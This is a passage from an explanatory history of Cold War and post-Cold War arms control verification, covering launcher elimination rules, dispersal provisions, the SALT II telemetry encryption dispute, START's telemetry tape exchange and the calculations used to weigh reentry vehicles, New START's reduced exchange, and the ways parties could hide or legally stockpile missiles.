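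The rules also forbade the owner to reattach the removed pieces. After completing the elimination procedure under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had welded sections back onto some of the vehicles that had carried SS-23 missiles.

Garages that had sheltered mobile launchers were an intermediate case. The owner had to dismantle and remove the building, destroy the foundation, and then leave the broken foundation uncovered for 90 days or until inspectors had seen it. Keeping the garage would have left the owner with a legal-looking place for a launcher that was no longer on the list.

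### Exercises and crises

Displays depended on launchers returning to known places, but armed forces also practise moving them away. START allowed each side up to two exercise dispersals of its mobile ICBMs in any two calendar years, each lasting at most 30 days. During a dispersal, the other side could not request a display at any base taking part, though road-mobile launchers still had to remain in their deployment areas. Afterwards, inspectors could visit up to 40 percent of the participating bases to check that the launchers there, together with any that had not returned, did not exceed the declared number.

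Once a year, each side announced a major bomber exercise, during which the other could not inspect the air bases involved. The American exercise was usually Global Shield. To make up for this, the other side could request one extra bomber display at a participating base within 30 days of receiving notice that the exercise had ended. It could make the request immediately, but inspections could not resume for three days.

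In a crisis, the owner could suspend displays by declaring an operational dispersal, which also let it stop sending most notices. A display left missiles in the open at a known place for several hours, so a government that feared an attack had good reason to refuse one. The treaty didn't limit how long a dispersal could last or how often a side could declare one, although the parties agreed that dispersals were only for crises and would be rare. Once one side had suspended displays, the other could do the same without dispersing its own forces. If the suspension interrupted a display, the request for it did not count.

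The right to request displays returned four days after the owner announced that the dispersal was over. Within 30 days of the end, the other side could make two extra requests, for mobile missile bases or air bases. According to the American analysis, these were also exempt from the limit of two per base each year. The owner now had to supply the suspended notices as well. Together, the requests and notices were meant to help restore the information that the other side would have had without the crisis. If both extra requests were for road-mobile missiles, they could cover at most a fifth of the launchers, though the whole force might have been on the move for months.

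## Why did coded flight-test signals become a dispute?

Open displays and demolished silos showed how many launchers a country had, but several SALT II limits concerned what its missiles could do. Most of the evidence about those capabilities came from flight tests, particularly the telemetry that missiles broadcast during them.

A test missile seldom survives its flight, so instruments on board radio their measurements to the ground. Engineers need this data most when something goes wrong. In March 1984 the Federation of American Scientists put the usual number of channels at 40 to 60, carrying data such as speed, acceleration, fuel consumption and the release of warheads. Anyone with a suitable antenna in the right place can also record these signals.

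### Listening from outside

Good sites were hard to find because a ground station generally needs a clear line to the missile, and many Soviet test ranges were far inside the country. The United States had posts in Iran, within reach of launches from Tyuratam. At the other end of the flight, an American system on Shemya Island picked up signals from missiles coming down on the Kamchatka peninsula, according to *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), a National Security Agency history. Ships, aircraft and satellites covered other parts of the route.

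Even uncoded telemetry was unlabeled. Analysts had to match the signal to a particular test, then work out what each channel measured, such as fuel flow or temperature, and on what scale. Any list of the channels they needed would therefore have shown how much of the telemetry they understood.

### What the readings were for

SALT II let each side test and deploy one new type of light ICBM. According to the January 1984 presidential report to Congress, published by the Reagan Library (1984), a missile counted as new if its throw-weight, launch-weight, length or largest diameter was more than 5 percent above or below that of an existing type. A different number of stages or another kind of propellant also made it new. If an existing type had a post-boost vehicle and a single reentry vehicle, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that the owner could not quickly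 replace it with several smaller ones.

The definition of throw-weight depended partly on performance in flight. In the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a device for aiming a single reentry vehicle counts towards throw-weight only if it can add no more than 1,000 metres per second to the vehicle's speed.

A photograph may give a missile's length, but not its weight. Telemetry allows an analyst to calculate it. Take a stage that burns with constant thrust. Thrust equals mass times acceleration, so if the acceleration rises from 40 to 50 metres per second squared while the engine burns 4,000 kilograms of fuel, the mass m at the start follows from

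40m = 50(m − 4,000), which gives m = 20,000 kilograms.

The same reasoning applies when a post-boost vehicle releases its only reentry vehicle. If the acceleration then doubles under the same thrust, the reentry vehicle made up half the combined mass. Real analysis was messier because thrust varies and measurements contain errors. But the first calculation fails if the fuel channel is coded, even if the analyst can read every other channel.

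### "Whenever such denial impedes verification"

SALT II let each party transmit telemetry as it liked, including in code, but prohibited "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever "such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

A tester could therefore hide a missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit, but not its throw-weight. Coding data needed to check a treaty limit was a violation unless American radars could measure the same values from outside, in which case the coding impeded nothing. Only the Americans knew what their radars could measure, and only the Soviet engineers knew for certain what the coded channels contained.

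The negotiators chose this wording deliberately. The CIA wanted a complete ban on encryption, but President Carter decided not to seek one. A ban would also have restricted American tests, and the United States had itself encrypted telemetry from some shorter-range missiles and a single-warhead ICBM. American negotiators were also reluctant to discuss telemetry in detail because they feared revealing what they could collect, while the Soviet side suspected them of using verification as a cover for seeking military secrets.

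*Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a trade press report of the time, says that the United States had complained about Soviet telemetry encryption in the Standing Consultative Commission under SALT I, and that the Soviet Union then stopped until its most recent tests. Senator Gordon Humphrey, an opponent of SALT II, dated large-scale encryption to 1974 and mentioned no pause (Humphrey (1980), in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*).

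According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a paper critical of the talks, American analysts eventually decoded telemetry from tests of the shorter-range SS-20 and came to believe that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it might have had intercontinental range. If this account is right, Washington also had to keep secret which Soviet codes it could break.

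### Two tests in 1978

On 29 July 1978 the Soviet Union tested an SS-18, its largest ICBM, with much of the telemetry in code. The Federation of American Scientists reports that this test and a second, on 21 December, were the first in which the Soviets encoded information that would have helped the United States determine throw-weight and the characteristics of the reentry vehicles. The second test took place while Secretary of State Vance was meeting Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko to settle the last points of the treaty.

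Vance wanted Gromyko to agree that the July test was an example of what the new rule would forbid. In *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance reports that Gromyko "did not contradict" this at their meeting on 23 December and would recommend the modified wording to the Politburo. This is some evidence of a shared understanding, but it was not a signed commitment.

The United States then tried to add the December test as a second example. In January 1979 it warned the Soviet Union that such encoding would violate the treaty, according to the New York Times report *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979). The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, accepted a note from Vance naming both dates. Citing whole tests let the Americans object without saying which channels they had missed, but it also left open how much telemetry the Soviet Union could encode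 in future tests.

At the Vienna summit in June 1979 the Soviet side went further and, according to the American executive branch, ruled out encrypting information about "parameters covered by the Treaty". Senate staff who examined the treaty still found "no agreed criteria" for deciding when a denial of telemetry could impede verification. Paul Warnke, one of the chief American negotiators, was comfortable with this because he expected the Standing Consultative Commission to resolve any problem. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, another participant, who had decided he could not support the treaty, called the December 1978 arrangement a "Catch 22".

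### The loss of Iran

The United States lost its monitoring posts in Iran to the revolution in early 1979, just as the wording was being tested. The posts had been close enough to Tyuratam to follow the early part of a flight, which matters for estimating a missile's launch weight.

Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, told senators that July that in Vienna he had withheld judgement on the treaty, partly for this reason. In testimony published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), he said that briefings in Washington had then satisfied him that no militarily significant violation could escape detection. The briefings were secret, so the public did not learn what had persuaded him.

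Milburn and Watman (1979), two researchers at Ohio State University, argued in *SALT II: Verification* that the loss was tolerable because checking a treaty takes less precision than planning for a war, and radars, infrared sensors and satellites could still observe each test. Humphrey thought American measurements were already too imprecise. He cited reports that American estimates of the volume of Soviet ICBMs were uncertain by about 10 percent, and asked how anyone could verify a change of 5 percent. His comparison is loose, because the treaty's 5 percent applied to length, diameter and the two weights, not to volume. His other example is stronger. The SS-19 first flew in early 1973, but American intelligence needed until early 1975 to estimate its size confidently enough to question Moscow, even though the Iranian posts were still working.

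### The American findings

Soviet encryption increased after the treaty was signed. Humphrey cites trade reports that a January 1980 test of a new submarine missile had more than 70 percent of its telemetry in code. For later missiles, the Federation of American Scientists found published figures ranging from 30 to 98 percent. These percentages don't show whether a test broke the rule, because a test with 10 percent of its channels in code might hide the fuel and acceleration readings that a test with 90 percent in code might leave open.

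In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that Soviet encryption was a violation, although the treaty had never entered into force. According to his report, both countries had a duty under international law until 1981 not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed, so encryption before then violated a legal obligation. After the United States announced that it would not ratify the treaty, only the two governments' political commitments remained, and Reagan reported that the Soviet Union had violated those as well.

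The report's main example was the SS-25. Moscow had already declared the SS-24 as its one new type, and maintained that the SS-25 was not one. The Americans needed the missile's throw-weight to test that claim, and they also needed the weight of its reentry vehicle to apply the 50 percent rule. They concluded that the SS-25 was probably an illegal new type, and that even if it was not, its reentry vehicle was too light. They based the second conclusion on "the one test for which data are available".

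The Federation of American Scientists agreed that the United States was probably justified in alleging a violation of the encryption rule, but doubted that the violation mattered much militarily. It argued that telemetry was only one source among many, and that a reentry vehicle weighing 40 to 50 percent of the throw-weight would leave little room for a second warhead. But a secret American report of 1984, as quoted by the Washington Times, found no "alternative, normally available sources of data" on the new missiles (Gertz (1985), in *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*). Both assessments may be right, since satellites could count SS-25s but not weigh them.

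Reagan repeated the finding in a February 1985 message and said that Moscow had not offered satisfactory explanations or adequate corrections (Reagan Library, 1985).

### "Which channels do you need?"

The Soviet Union denied that its encryption impeded verification. When the Americans raised the SS-25 in the Standing Consultative Commission, the Soviet commissioner added that neither side had "strict obligations" under an unratified treaty, according to Gertz's account of the secret report.

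The Soviet side also offered to discuss the subject if the United States would say which channels it needed. According to unnamed officials who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington replied that Moscow already knew and that further discussion was unnecessary. Gertz, citing the secret report, gives a different reason for the refusal: the Soviet commissioner had asked the Americans to specify the information they could not pick up, and an answer would have revealed the limits of their collectors. The two accounts agree that Moscow asked and Washington declined, but both rely on leaks, because the public presidential reports mention neither the request nor the refusal.

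The two reasons seem to conflict, because repeating what Moscow already knew would have revealed nothing. They are easier to reconcile if the Soviet Union knew which quantities the treaty limited, which anyone could read in the text, but not how the Americans measured them. If a list included fuel flow but not acceleration, for example, a Soviet engineer could infer that American radars measured acceleration well enough without telemetry. A channel missing from the list might also be one the Americans did not need for verification, so the Soviet Union could encode it without objection, even if it was valuable to American military planners.

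Knowing which channels mattered might also have helped the Soviet Union mislead the United States. Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist at the Hoover Institution, complained to Gertz that the United States had built its systems without asking what the Soviet Union would do once it learned about them, including what it might send over a channel it knew the Americans were reading.

The Federation of American Scientists thought Washington should name the channels anyway. It argued that if the Soviet Union was already encoding them, naming them would reveal little and would put pressure on Moscow to stop. The argument is fair for channels the Americans had once been able to read, but weaker for any they had never managed to collect.

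### Asking for everything

The same difficulty returned in the START talks. In 1990 negotiators were considering a minimum power of one watt for telemetry broadcasts. Martin Faga, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American reconnaissance satellites, objected in *DNRO-DCI Memo Re* (1990). He wanted each side to keep broadcasting under its "current practices", which would preserve the signals' strength and other features, and to hand over its telemetry data as well.

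That November the White House staff asked which parameters American intelligence would want if it had to specify them. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990) supplied some in reply, but still recommended instead a general duty to keep practices "sufficient" for monitoring, judged against current practices. The covering note records that Admiral Studemann disagreed and favoured negotiating detailed technical parameters from the start. The memo described existing collection as "adequate but not robust". The government blacked out the recommended parameter values when it released the memo in 2019.

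A promise to continue current practices lets the monitoring side protect its sensors without describing them. The promise works only while the old signals remain good enough for monitoring, which is why the satellite agency also wanted the data exchange. START went further by banning encryption, with limited exceptions, and requiring the parties to exchange tapes of the signals. The United States no longer had to show that encryption had kept its sensors from getting the data they needed, because encryption itself was a breach unless an exception applied.

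The drawback was that each side had to disclose far more about its own testing than the other needed to verify the treaty. SALT II had not required such broad disclosure, but it left the Americans trying to prove which flight-test signals they could not read without revealing how good their interception was.

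## What did the exchange of telemetry tapes reveal?

START required each side to give the other a recording of the telemetry from every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM. The recording came with enough explanation to work out how the missile had accelerated and when it had released its reentry vehicles. American analysts, who had argued in the SALT II years about channels they could not read, would now receive the telemetry directly from the other side.

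The public never saw the recordings. A later annex, the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, bars each government from publishing the data it receives on the tapes or the information that accompanies them, although the government that conducted the test may publish its own data. Outsiders can therefore work out what kinds of information could be learned from the tapes, but not what was learned about any particular missile.

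### What the tester had to send

Article X, in the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, first requires the tester to take measurements on board the missile during each flight test and broadcast all of them. Without this rule, a government could have flown a missile that transmitted nothing and said it had nothing to record. The tester still decided what to measure and how to transmit it, but engineers who left an instrument off a test missile would lose data that they needed themselves.

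The article then prohibits any activity that denies "full access" to the telemetry, and names four:

- **Encryption** makes the signal look random to anyone without the key.
- **Jamming** drowns the signal in interference on the same frequency.
- **Narrow directional beaming** sends the signal only towards the tester's own receivers. In a joint statement, the two sides agreed that missiles should broadcast in nearly every direction.
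- **Encapsulation** means recording data on board for later recovery, for example in a capsule that the missile ejects.

START had looser rules for reentry vehicles, so it also prohibited them from broadcasting data about the booster stages or the post-boost vehicle. According to the American analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, this was meant to stop a tester from putting booster data into a signal it had more freedom to hide.

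In July 1991, as a gesture of goodwill, both governments promised to stop encrypting and jamming telemetry 120 days after START was signed. The promise lasted for a year or until the treaty took effect, whichever came first. Unless they renewed it, it expired about two years before the treaty took effect.

### What came with the tape

The tester originally had 50 days to deliver its tapes, but the parties later extended this to 65 days, the figure in the amended *Protocol on Telemetric Information*. The tester could send copies, and could merge recordings from several ground stations as long as it left nothing out. It also had to identify any gaps or poor-quality stretches and explain them where possible.

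A tape of digital telemetry records a long string of ones and zeros, which the missile sends in repeating blocks called frames. Each frame contains a fixed number of "words", and each word may hold one measurement. Suppose a frame has 100 words of 10 bits and the missile sends 20 frames a second. Anyone who knows this layout can separate the 20,000 bits that arrive each second into channels.

START therefore required the tester to supply "interpretive data" describing the layout: the length of words and frames, the pattern marking the start of each frame, the position of each measurement, and how the equipment represented negative numbers.

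The tester did not have to say what every channel meant. It had to name channels and explain how to convert their numbers into physical units only where the other side needed them to determine three things:

- the acceleration of the booster stages and the post-boost vehicle
- the times at which these separated
- the times of commands to separate reentry vehicles, and of the actual releases

Any other channel could have a label that didn't identify what it measured. Fuel flow, for example, might appear only as "element 47", followed by a series of readable numbers.

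This list partly settled the earlier dispute over which channels the United States needed. It named physical quantities that followed from the treaty's limits, so agreeing to it probably revealed little about what American antennas could pick up.

The tester also had to supply an acceleration profile, calculated from all relevant measurements, including any made outside the missile, such as radar tracking. The profile gave the missile's acceleration in three dimensions at least five times a second, with a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared if the tester could achieve it. A tester with no relevant measurements still had to supply a profile based on engineering estimates, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*.

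Another annex, the U.S. Department of State's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information*, required the profile to continue for at least ten seconds after the last release procedure, or until the vehicle stopped responding to control signals. A tester that ended the profile for the second reason had to say so. These rules made it harder to end the profile just before an extra release.

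#### Machines and complaints

The two countries used different recorders, so a tape was of little use without the right machine. START required each side to demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment and let the other acquire the equipment. The United States and Russia later agreed that each would supply and install a set of playback equipment for the other at its own expense. Russia's first list includes two magnetic tape recorders and a demodulator. The American items include a Panasonic video cassette recorder and an RCA colour monitor.

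If a tape was incomplete or too poor to process, the receiving side had 45 days to complain. The tester then had 30 days to explain the problem or, if possible, send new copies. Under the original deadlines, a tester that flew a missile on 1 March could deliver the tapes on 20 April, receive a complaint on 4 June and answer on 4 July. If the answer did not satisfy the receiving side, the dispute could go to the joint commission.

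### Checking the tape against the broadcast

The government under suspicion supplied the tape and might have edited it. Analysts on the other side could check the tape against whatever their own antennas had recorded of the broadcast during the flight. Any difference that reception errors could not explain would suggest tampering.

The comparison works even if the antennas catch only part of the flight, because the tester does not know exactly which parts they recorded. Suppose the tester alters five separate passages, and the other side had an even chance of recording each one. The chance that it recorded at least one is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 percent. The tester would do better to alter only the passages that foreign antennas were least likely to have recorded. After the United States lost its posts in Iran, the early part of a flight from Tyuratam was an obvious candidate.

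Altered numbers on a telemetry tape would have to fit the rest of the flight. If a forger lowered the recorded acceleration by 0.2 metres per second squared for a minute, the missile's speed calculated from the tape would be 12 metres per second too low. On an intercontinental path, that error would move the calculated landing point by tens of kilometres. Radars that tracked the missile would show that it had landed elsewhere.

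In a November 1990 memo, the National Reconnaissance Office recommended the tapes "as an enhancement" to continued Soviet broadcasts. The quality of American interception varied during a test and from one launch to the next, and the tapes could fill those gaps.

Article X omits the promise about transmitter power that the agency had asked for. If the testing side reduced its power, it would have had to argue that it was not denying the other side full access.

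### Eleven tests with exceptions

Each side could encapsulate or encrypt some measurements on up to eleven flight tests a year. A test that used both methods counted twice. No more than four of the eleven could involve any one type of missile that had ever flown with a post-boost vehicle. Each side could conceal only data on the front section, which includes the reentry vehicles. Data on the booster stages and the post-boost vehicle had to remain open on every test.

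Testers used encapsulation partly because radio signals cannot get through the plasma of charged particles that friction creates around a reentry vehicle as it enters the atmosphere. START let the tester record measurements while the plasma blocked transmission, but required it to hand over any recording it recovered. When possible, the vehicle also had to broadcast its measurements from before and after the plasma phase, so that the other side could check whether the recording was authentic.

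The American Minuteman II could encapsulate reentry vehicle data throughout its flight. Its designers had built it that way, and changing such an old system would have been difficult and expensive.

The limits on encryption were tighter. A tester could encrypt telemetry only in tests of retired or former types of missile, and in up to two tests a year of a single existing type. It had to name that type 30 days before the first such test and could not switch to another until the named type was retired. It could encrypt data from the front section only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile.

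The official analyses do not list the secrets these exceptions were meant to protect, but the rules suggest some. Measurements from a reentry vehicle can show how it behaves in the atmosphere, which affects its accuracy, and START did not limit accuracy. The front section might also carry cameras or other sensors, and START allowed missiles to be used in missile defence tests. A government could therefore use a retired missile in an experiment without sharing the results with its rival.

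The tester did not have to explain the format of signals from a reentry vehicle, so some information stayed secret even when the signals were unencrypted. This may be one reason governments seldom needed the exceptions. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, a U.S. Senate committee report on New START, says the parties "rarely used" them. It also mentions persistent disputes over the telemetry rules but does not describe any.

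### Weighing a reentry vehicle

As under SALT II, analysts could work out mass from thrust and acceleration, and the acceleration profile let them do so for each reentry vehicle in turn. When a post-boost vehicle of mass M releases a mass m under constant thrust F, its acceleration rises from a1 = F/M to a2 = F/(M − m), which gives

m = M(1 − a1/a2).

Take a loaded post-boost vehicle with a mass of 2,000 kilograms and a thrust of 4,000 newtons. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real missile. The vehicle accelerates at 2.0 metres per second squared. If the acceleration then rises to 2.22, the vehicle has released about 200 kilograms. Further releases look like this:

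| Release procedure | Mass before (kg) | Acceleration before (m/s²) | Acceleration after (m/s²) | Mass released (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 200 |
| Second | 1,800 | 2.22 | 2.50 | 200 |
| Third | 1,600 | 2.50 | 2.86 | 200 |
| Fourth, with nothing released | 1,400 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 0 |

The calculation leaves out the fuel that the engine burns between readings, any change in thrust, and the push that the reentry vehicle may give the post-boost vehicle as it leaves. With an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres per second, the engine in this example would burn about 1.3 kilograms of fuel a second. Burning fuel also raises the acceleration, but gradually, so an analyst would see a gentle slope with a sudden step at each release. A real post-boost vehicle may also turn or stop its engine to release an object, so the analyst would have to find stretches of similar thrust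 before and after the release.

Measurement error is a bigger problem. If each reading could be wrong by 0.1 metres per second squared, a single pair of readings would put the released mass anywhere from about 20 to 360 kilograms. Averaging the readings from ten seconds on each side of the release, 50 before and 50 after, reduces the uncertainty to about 17 kilograms if the errors are random and typically about 0.1. An instrument that always reads 0.1 too high has little effect because the error is in both averages. The answer becomes 191 kilograms.

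Acceleration shows only that the vehicle lost a tenth of its mass. To convert that to kilograms, an analyst also needs the vehicle's total mass or its thrust. START did not require the tester to identify the channel for thrust, so analysts had to start from declared figures or their own estimates.

An analyst who knows the thrust can also work in the other direction and estimate the whole load. In the example, the 2,000 kilograms left after the last booster stage drops away are roughly the throw-weight that the missile demonstrated on that flight. Small errors could add up across a force. A country that declared the throw-weight of each of its 500 missiles 200 kilograms too low would hide 100 metric tons, nearly 3 percent of START's limit of 3,600.

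### From releases to warheads

The fourth line of the table matters because START counted simulated releases. The number of reentry vehicles counted for a flight test was the number the missile released plus the number of times it went through the release procedure without releasing one. The missile in the table released three reentry vehicles but counted as having flown with four.

Without this rule, a government could have put three reentry vehicles on a missile and rehearsed ten releases. Its engineers would have learned most of what they needed to deploy ten warheads, while the missile counted as carrying three under the treaty. Releases of decoys and other devices for getting past defences did not count if the missile used a different procedure for them.

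Analysts needed two kinds of data to recognise a simulated release. The named channels gave the time of each separation command, and the acceleration profile showed whether the vehicle became lighter. A command with no step in acceleration suggested that the release was simulated.

For existing missile types, the parties had agreed how many warheads to attribute to each missile, and START prohibited flight tests with more. The SS-18 counted as carrying ten, so a tape showing an eleventh release procedure would have revealed a violation in a single flight. A fourth release on the SS-N-18, which counted as carrying three, would also have been a violation. Tests with three releases were weaker evidence of compliance, since they could not prove that no SS-N-18 carried more.

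START attributed to each new type of missile the largest number of reentry vehicles used in any test of that type. That gave the owner a reason to test with fewer than the missile could carry, so the negotiators added a minimum, informally called the "40 percent rule". The parties calculated this minimum by dividing 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, then rounding down.

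The American analysis gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of that vehicle is 4.4, so the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads, even if it has only ever flown with one. If the lightest reentry vehicle weighed 85 kilograms, the result would be 5.2 and the minimum would be five. A difference of 15 kilograms could add one warhead to the count for every missile of that type, which helps explain why the negotiators cared so much about the quality of acceleration data.

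Reentry vehicles typically take up about half the throw-weight of a modern missile. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient, and it did not want those missiles counted as carrying more warheads than they could. The rule did not automatically cover missiles with several reentry vehicles and a front section of a fundamentally new design. The joint commission had to agree whether the rule applied to them, and until it did, only the flight-test count applied. Each side could have no more than two such types.

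### New START's smaller exchange

New START dropped most of the limits that had made telemetry necessary. It had no cap on throw-weight, and it counted the warheads actually on each missile, a number inspectors could check at the base. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, said "we don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty". The treaty kept the exchange of telemetry as a way to build confidence.

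*New START ABA*, the American government's article-by-article analysis, describes how the exchange worked under New START. The two sides met within the first 65 days of each year to discuss the previous year's launches. They agreed to share recordings from the same number of launches, no more than five each. Each side chose which of its own launches to share and had 60 days from the decision to deliver the recordings. The recording of an early January launch could therefore arrive 16 months later, compared with about two months under START.

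The exchanges also contained less information. The telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, excludes all data from reentry vehicles. It requires the tester to describe the layout of the frames, but not to name the acceleration channels or supply an acceleration profile. A tester that did not intend to offer a launch for exchange could deny access to the broadcast by any method, including encryption.

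The annex required a tester to decide which launches were eligible for sharing before it knew how they would turn out. If it might want to share a launch, it had to announce the frequencies beforehand and leave the signal open. It could still choose among the eligible launches later.

#### Missile defence and the Senate

*Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021), a study from the Moscow-based PIR Center, reconstructs the negotiations partly from leaked American cables. The United States began by seeking an unlimited exchange of telemetry, while Russia wanted to share less. American negotiators argued that telemetry would help them judge new missiles and how many warheads each could carry. The Russians replied that neither side's draft mentioned throw-weight, so the parties needed only to count warheads.

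Moscow also feared that telemetry would help the United States build missile defences. An interceptor has to fly to where the missile will be, and knowing how a Russian booster accelerates makes that point easier to predict. The ABM Treaty restricted both sides' defences when they agreed to exchange tapes under START, but the United States had since withdrawn from it.

The timing was bad for Russia too, because it was testing new missiles and the United States was not. An equal exchange of tapes would have taught the United States more than it taught Russia. Russian officials also complained that the United States had got around START's telemetry rules by developing the Trident II missile jointly with Britain. Semenov doubts that this mattered much, since the British seldom test the missile.

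Russia accepted the exchange only when the treaty also acknowledged the relationship between offensive weapons and missile defences. According to Semenov, the recordings are useless for developing missile defences without acceleration data, but that may be too strong. The recordings could still include signals from the booster stages, and an analyst might recognise the acceleration channel by its shape, because the readings drop sharply each time an engine stops. The analyst would then have to work out the scale, perhaps by comparing the readings with radar tracks.

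Pressure for the exchange came largely from the Senate, which had to approve the treaty. After a group of senators visited the talks, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, was told to do her best to include telemetry. The Senate committee argued in its report that recordings could still give useful insights into Russian weapons and help each side show that it was not developing undeclared capabilities.

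The committee also worried that Russia, with few new American missiles to study, might ask for telemetry from missile defence interceptors in return. It therefore recommended a condition requiring the president to certify that New START did not oblige the United States to provide such telemetry. The Russian parliament's ratification law allowed telemetry exchanges only after the two sides had agreed on all the procedures.

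#### The choice of tests

The U.S. Senate report had warned that Russian telemetry needed to be "meaningful", and critics soon argued that it would not be. For 2011, the two sides agreed to exchange data on one launch each. The Daily Signal, a news site founded by the Heritage Foundation, predicted that Russia would share telemetry from tests of ageing missiles and encrypt telemetry from tests of new ones, so that American understanding of the Russian force would decline over time.

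The rules did allow this. Semenov estimates that when the parties signed the treaty, Russia conducted about ten launches a year and the United States no more than five. A single exchange would cover about a tenth of the Russian tests, and even the maximum of five exchanges would let Russia withhold about half. He presents that as an advantage for Russia. The Daily Signal article does not show which missile Russia chose, and it is unclear from the public record whether the article's prediction came true.

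A poor choice of tests did little to weaken verification of New START's limits, because inspectors could still count the warheads on deployed missiles. It mattered more for judging what Russia might do after leaving the treaty. A missile that carries three warheads but has room for six could double its load without a new launcher, and flight tests are among the best evidence of that spare room. A Russian tape of an old missile, whose capacity the Americans already knew from START, would add almost nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that even this limited exchange stopped when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

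## What could a party still hide?

An analyst with a complete set of telemetry tapes could learn what a missile was capable of, but not how many such missiles a government had or where it kept them. A government that wanted more weapons than a treaty allowed had three broad options. It could declare six launchers at a base and keep eight there. It could put the extra two at an undeclared site. Or it could obey the treaty, store missiles that the treaty did not limit, and load them into launchers after withdrawing.

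### False entries at declared sites

Negotiators designed most cooperative measures to catch evasion at declared bases. At these bases, the other side knew where to look and what number to expect. It could count garages, ask for the roofs to be opened and, under START, read serial numbers.

The Office of Technology Assessment describes a way to hide illegal launchers, which it calls "hot bunking". Illegal launchers alternate with legal ones in the same garages, so no picture of the base shows more than the declared number. The Office suggests two remedies. If owners had to announce every departure from a base, any unannounced launcher on the road would be a violation in itself. And if inspectors repeatedly read tags at short notice, they would very likely come across an illegal missile. The Office correctly expected START to leave out the first remedy for launchers that stayed in their deployment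 areas, so the serial numbers mattered more.

The INF Treaty provides examples of errors at declared sites. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* reports that American teams made 129 inspections in July and August 1988 to check the Soviet data and found it broadly accurate. A 1993 report to Congress, reprinted in part in Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005), lists the lapses: the Soviets had to correct some of their figures in the summer of 1988, two SS-12 missiles were still at a base in Saryozek when they should have been gone, and some SS-20s stood for a while just outside two elimination sites. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate, blames most of the lapses on sloppiness and considers none militarily significant.

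### Legal ways round START

Cooperative measures could not prevent a party from building up a legal reserve. They could help the other side estimate its size.

START's loosest limits were on spare missiles for silos and submarines and on missiles that carried fewer warheads than they could. The Office of Technology Assessment's main example is again the SS-N-23, which counted as four warheads but apparently had room for ten. If the Soviet Union had loaded all ten, the United States could have responded by increasing the load on its Trident II missiles from 8 warheads to 12. That would have added 96 warheads to each 24-missile submarine, as many as a Soviet submarine would have gained. The extra warheads might not have increased Soviet striking power in proportion to their number, because ten warheads that share the weight of four each have a smaller explosive yield and do less damage to a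 hardened target such as a silo.

A country could similarly fly its conventional bombers to a nuclear base and convert them there for nuclear use, though START's counting rules for bombers were already so generous that it had little reason to. It could also try to base spare submarine missiles on land, but it would need secret launch sites, for which the missiles were not well suited.

Stored missiles had worried Americans since SALT II, which banned systems for "rapid reload" of ICBM launchers without defining the term. The United States informally took it to mean under 24 hours, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*. In December 1978, a congressional panel warned that the Soviet Union could already reload silos for the SS-17 and SS-18. These missiles left the silo before their engines lit, so launches did little damage to it. Humphrey counted more than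 1,300 old ICBMs in Soviet stockpiles, all excluded from SALT II's totals.

New START dropped the cap of 250 spare mobile missiles. Ford (2010), in *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, pointed out that each side could keep as many missiles as it liked, with any number of warheads, provided they were not in launchers. A crew might reload a mobile launcher in under four hours, and satellites might not find it in that time. Ford is right about the limits on spare missiles, but New START required each side to number and declare them. The United States therefore had a figure for the Russian reserve, but no right to object to its size.

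### Why cheat when hoarding is legal?

The same loopholes weakened the case for breaking the treaty. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment set out what the Soviet Union might hope to gain from illegal ICBMs, with an objection to each motive:

| Possible Soviet aim | Objection |
|---|---|
| Disarm the United States in a first strike | Unlikely to succeed against American submarines, bombers and ICBMs together |
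| Destroy American ICBMs in a first strike | The Soviet Union could probably already destroy those in silos, and mobile ones would be extremely hard to hit |
| Cover more hardened targets that it needed to hit quickly | It already had many weapons for each such target |
| Protect a reserve force by concealing it | Its declared mobile missiles should already survive an attack |
| Prepare to expand quickly after leaving the treaty | Storing legally produced missiles would be cheaper and easier |

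The study still recommended watching for illegal missiles. People disagree about what counts as a significant advantage, and a small hidden force would matter more if later treaties cut legal forces deeply. It also argued that cheating, however unattractive, "should not be free".

The table is reliable only if governments weigh advantages against disadvantages, as it assumes. Nine months before the study appeared, American officials learned of a set of missiles that Moscow had not declared, and they could not agree on why.

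### The SS-23s missing from the INF data

The SS-23 was a mobile Soviet missile in the INF Treaty's shorter-range class. The Soviet Union declared 239 of them and destroyed them all while American inspectors watched. On 7 March 1990, East Germany acknowledged that it had 24 more, with four launchers, four transporters and its own repair facilities. It described the warheads as non-nuclear.

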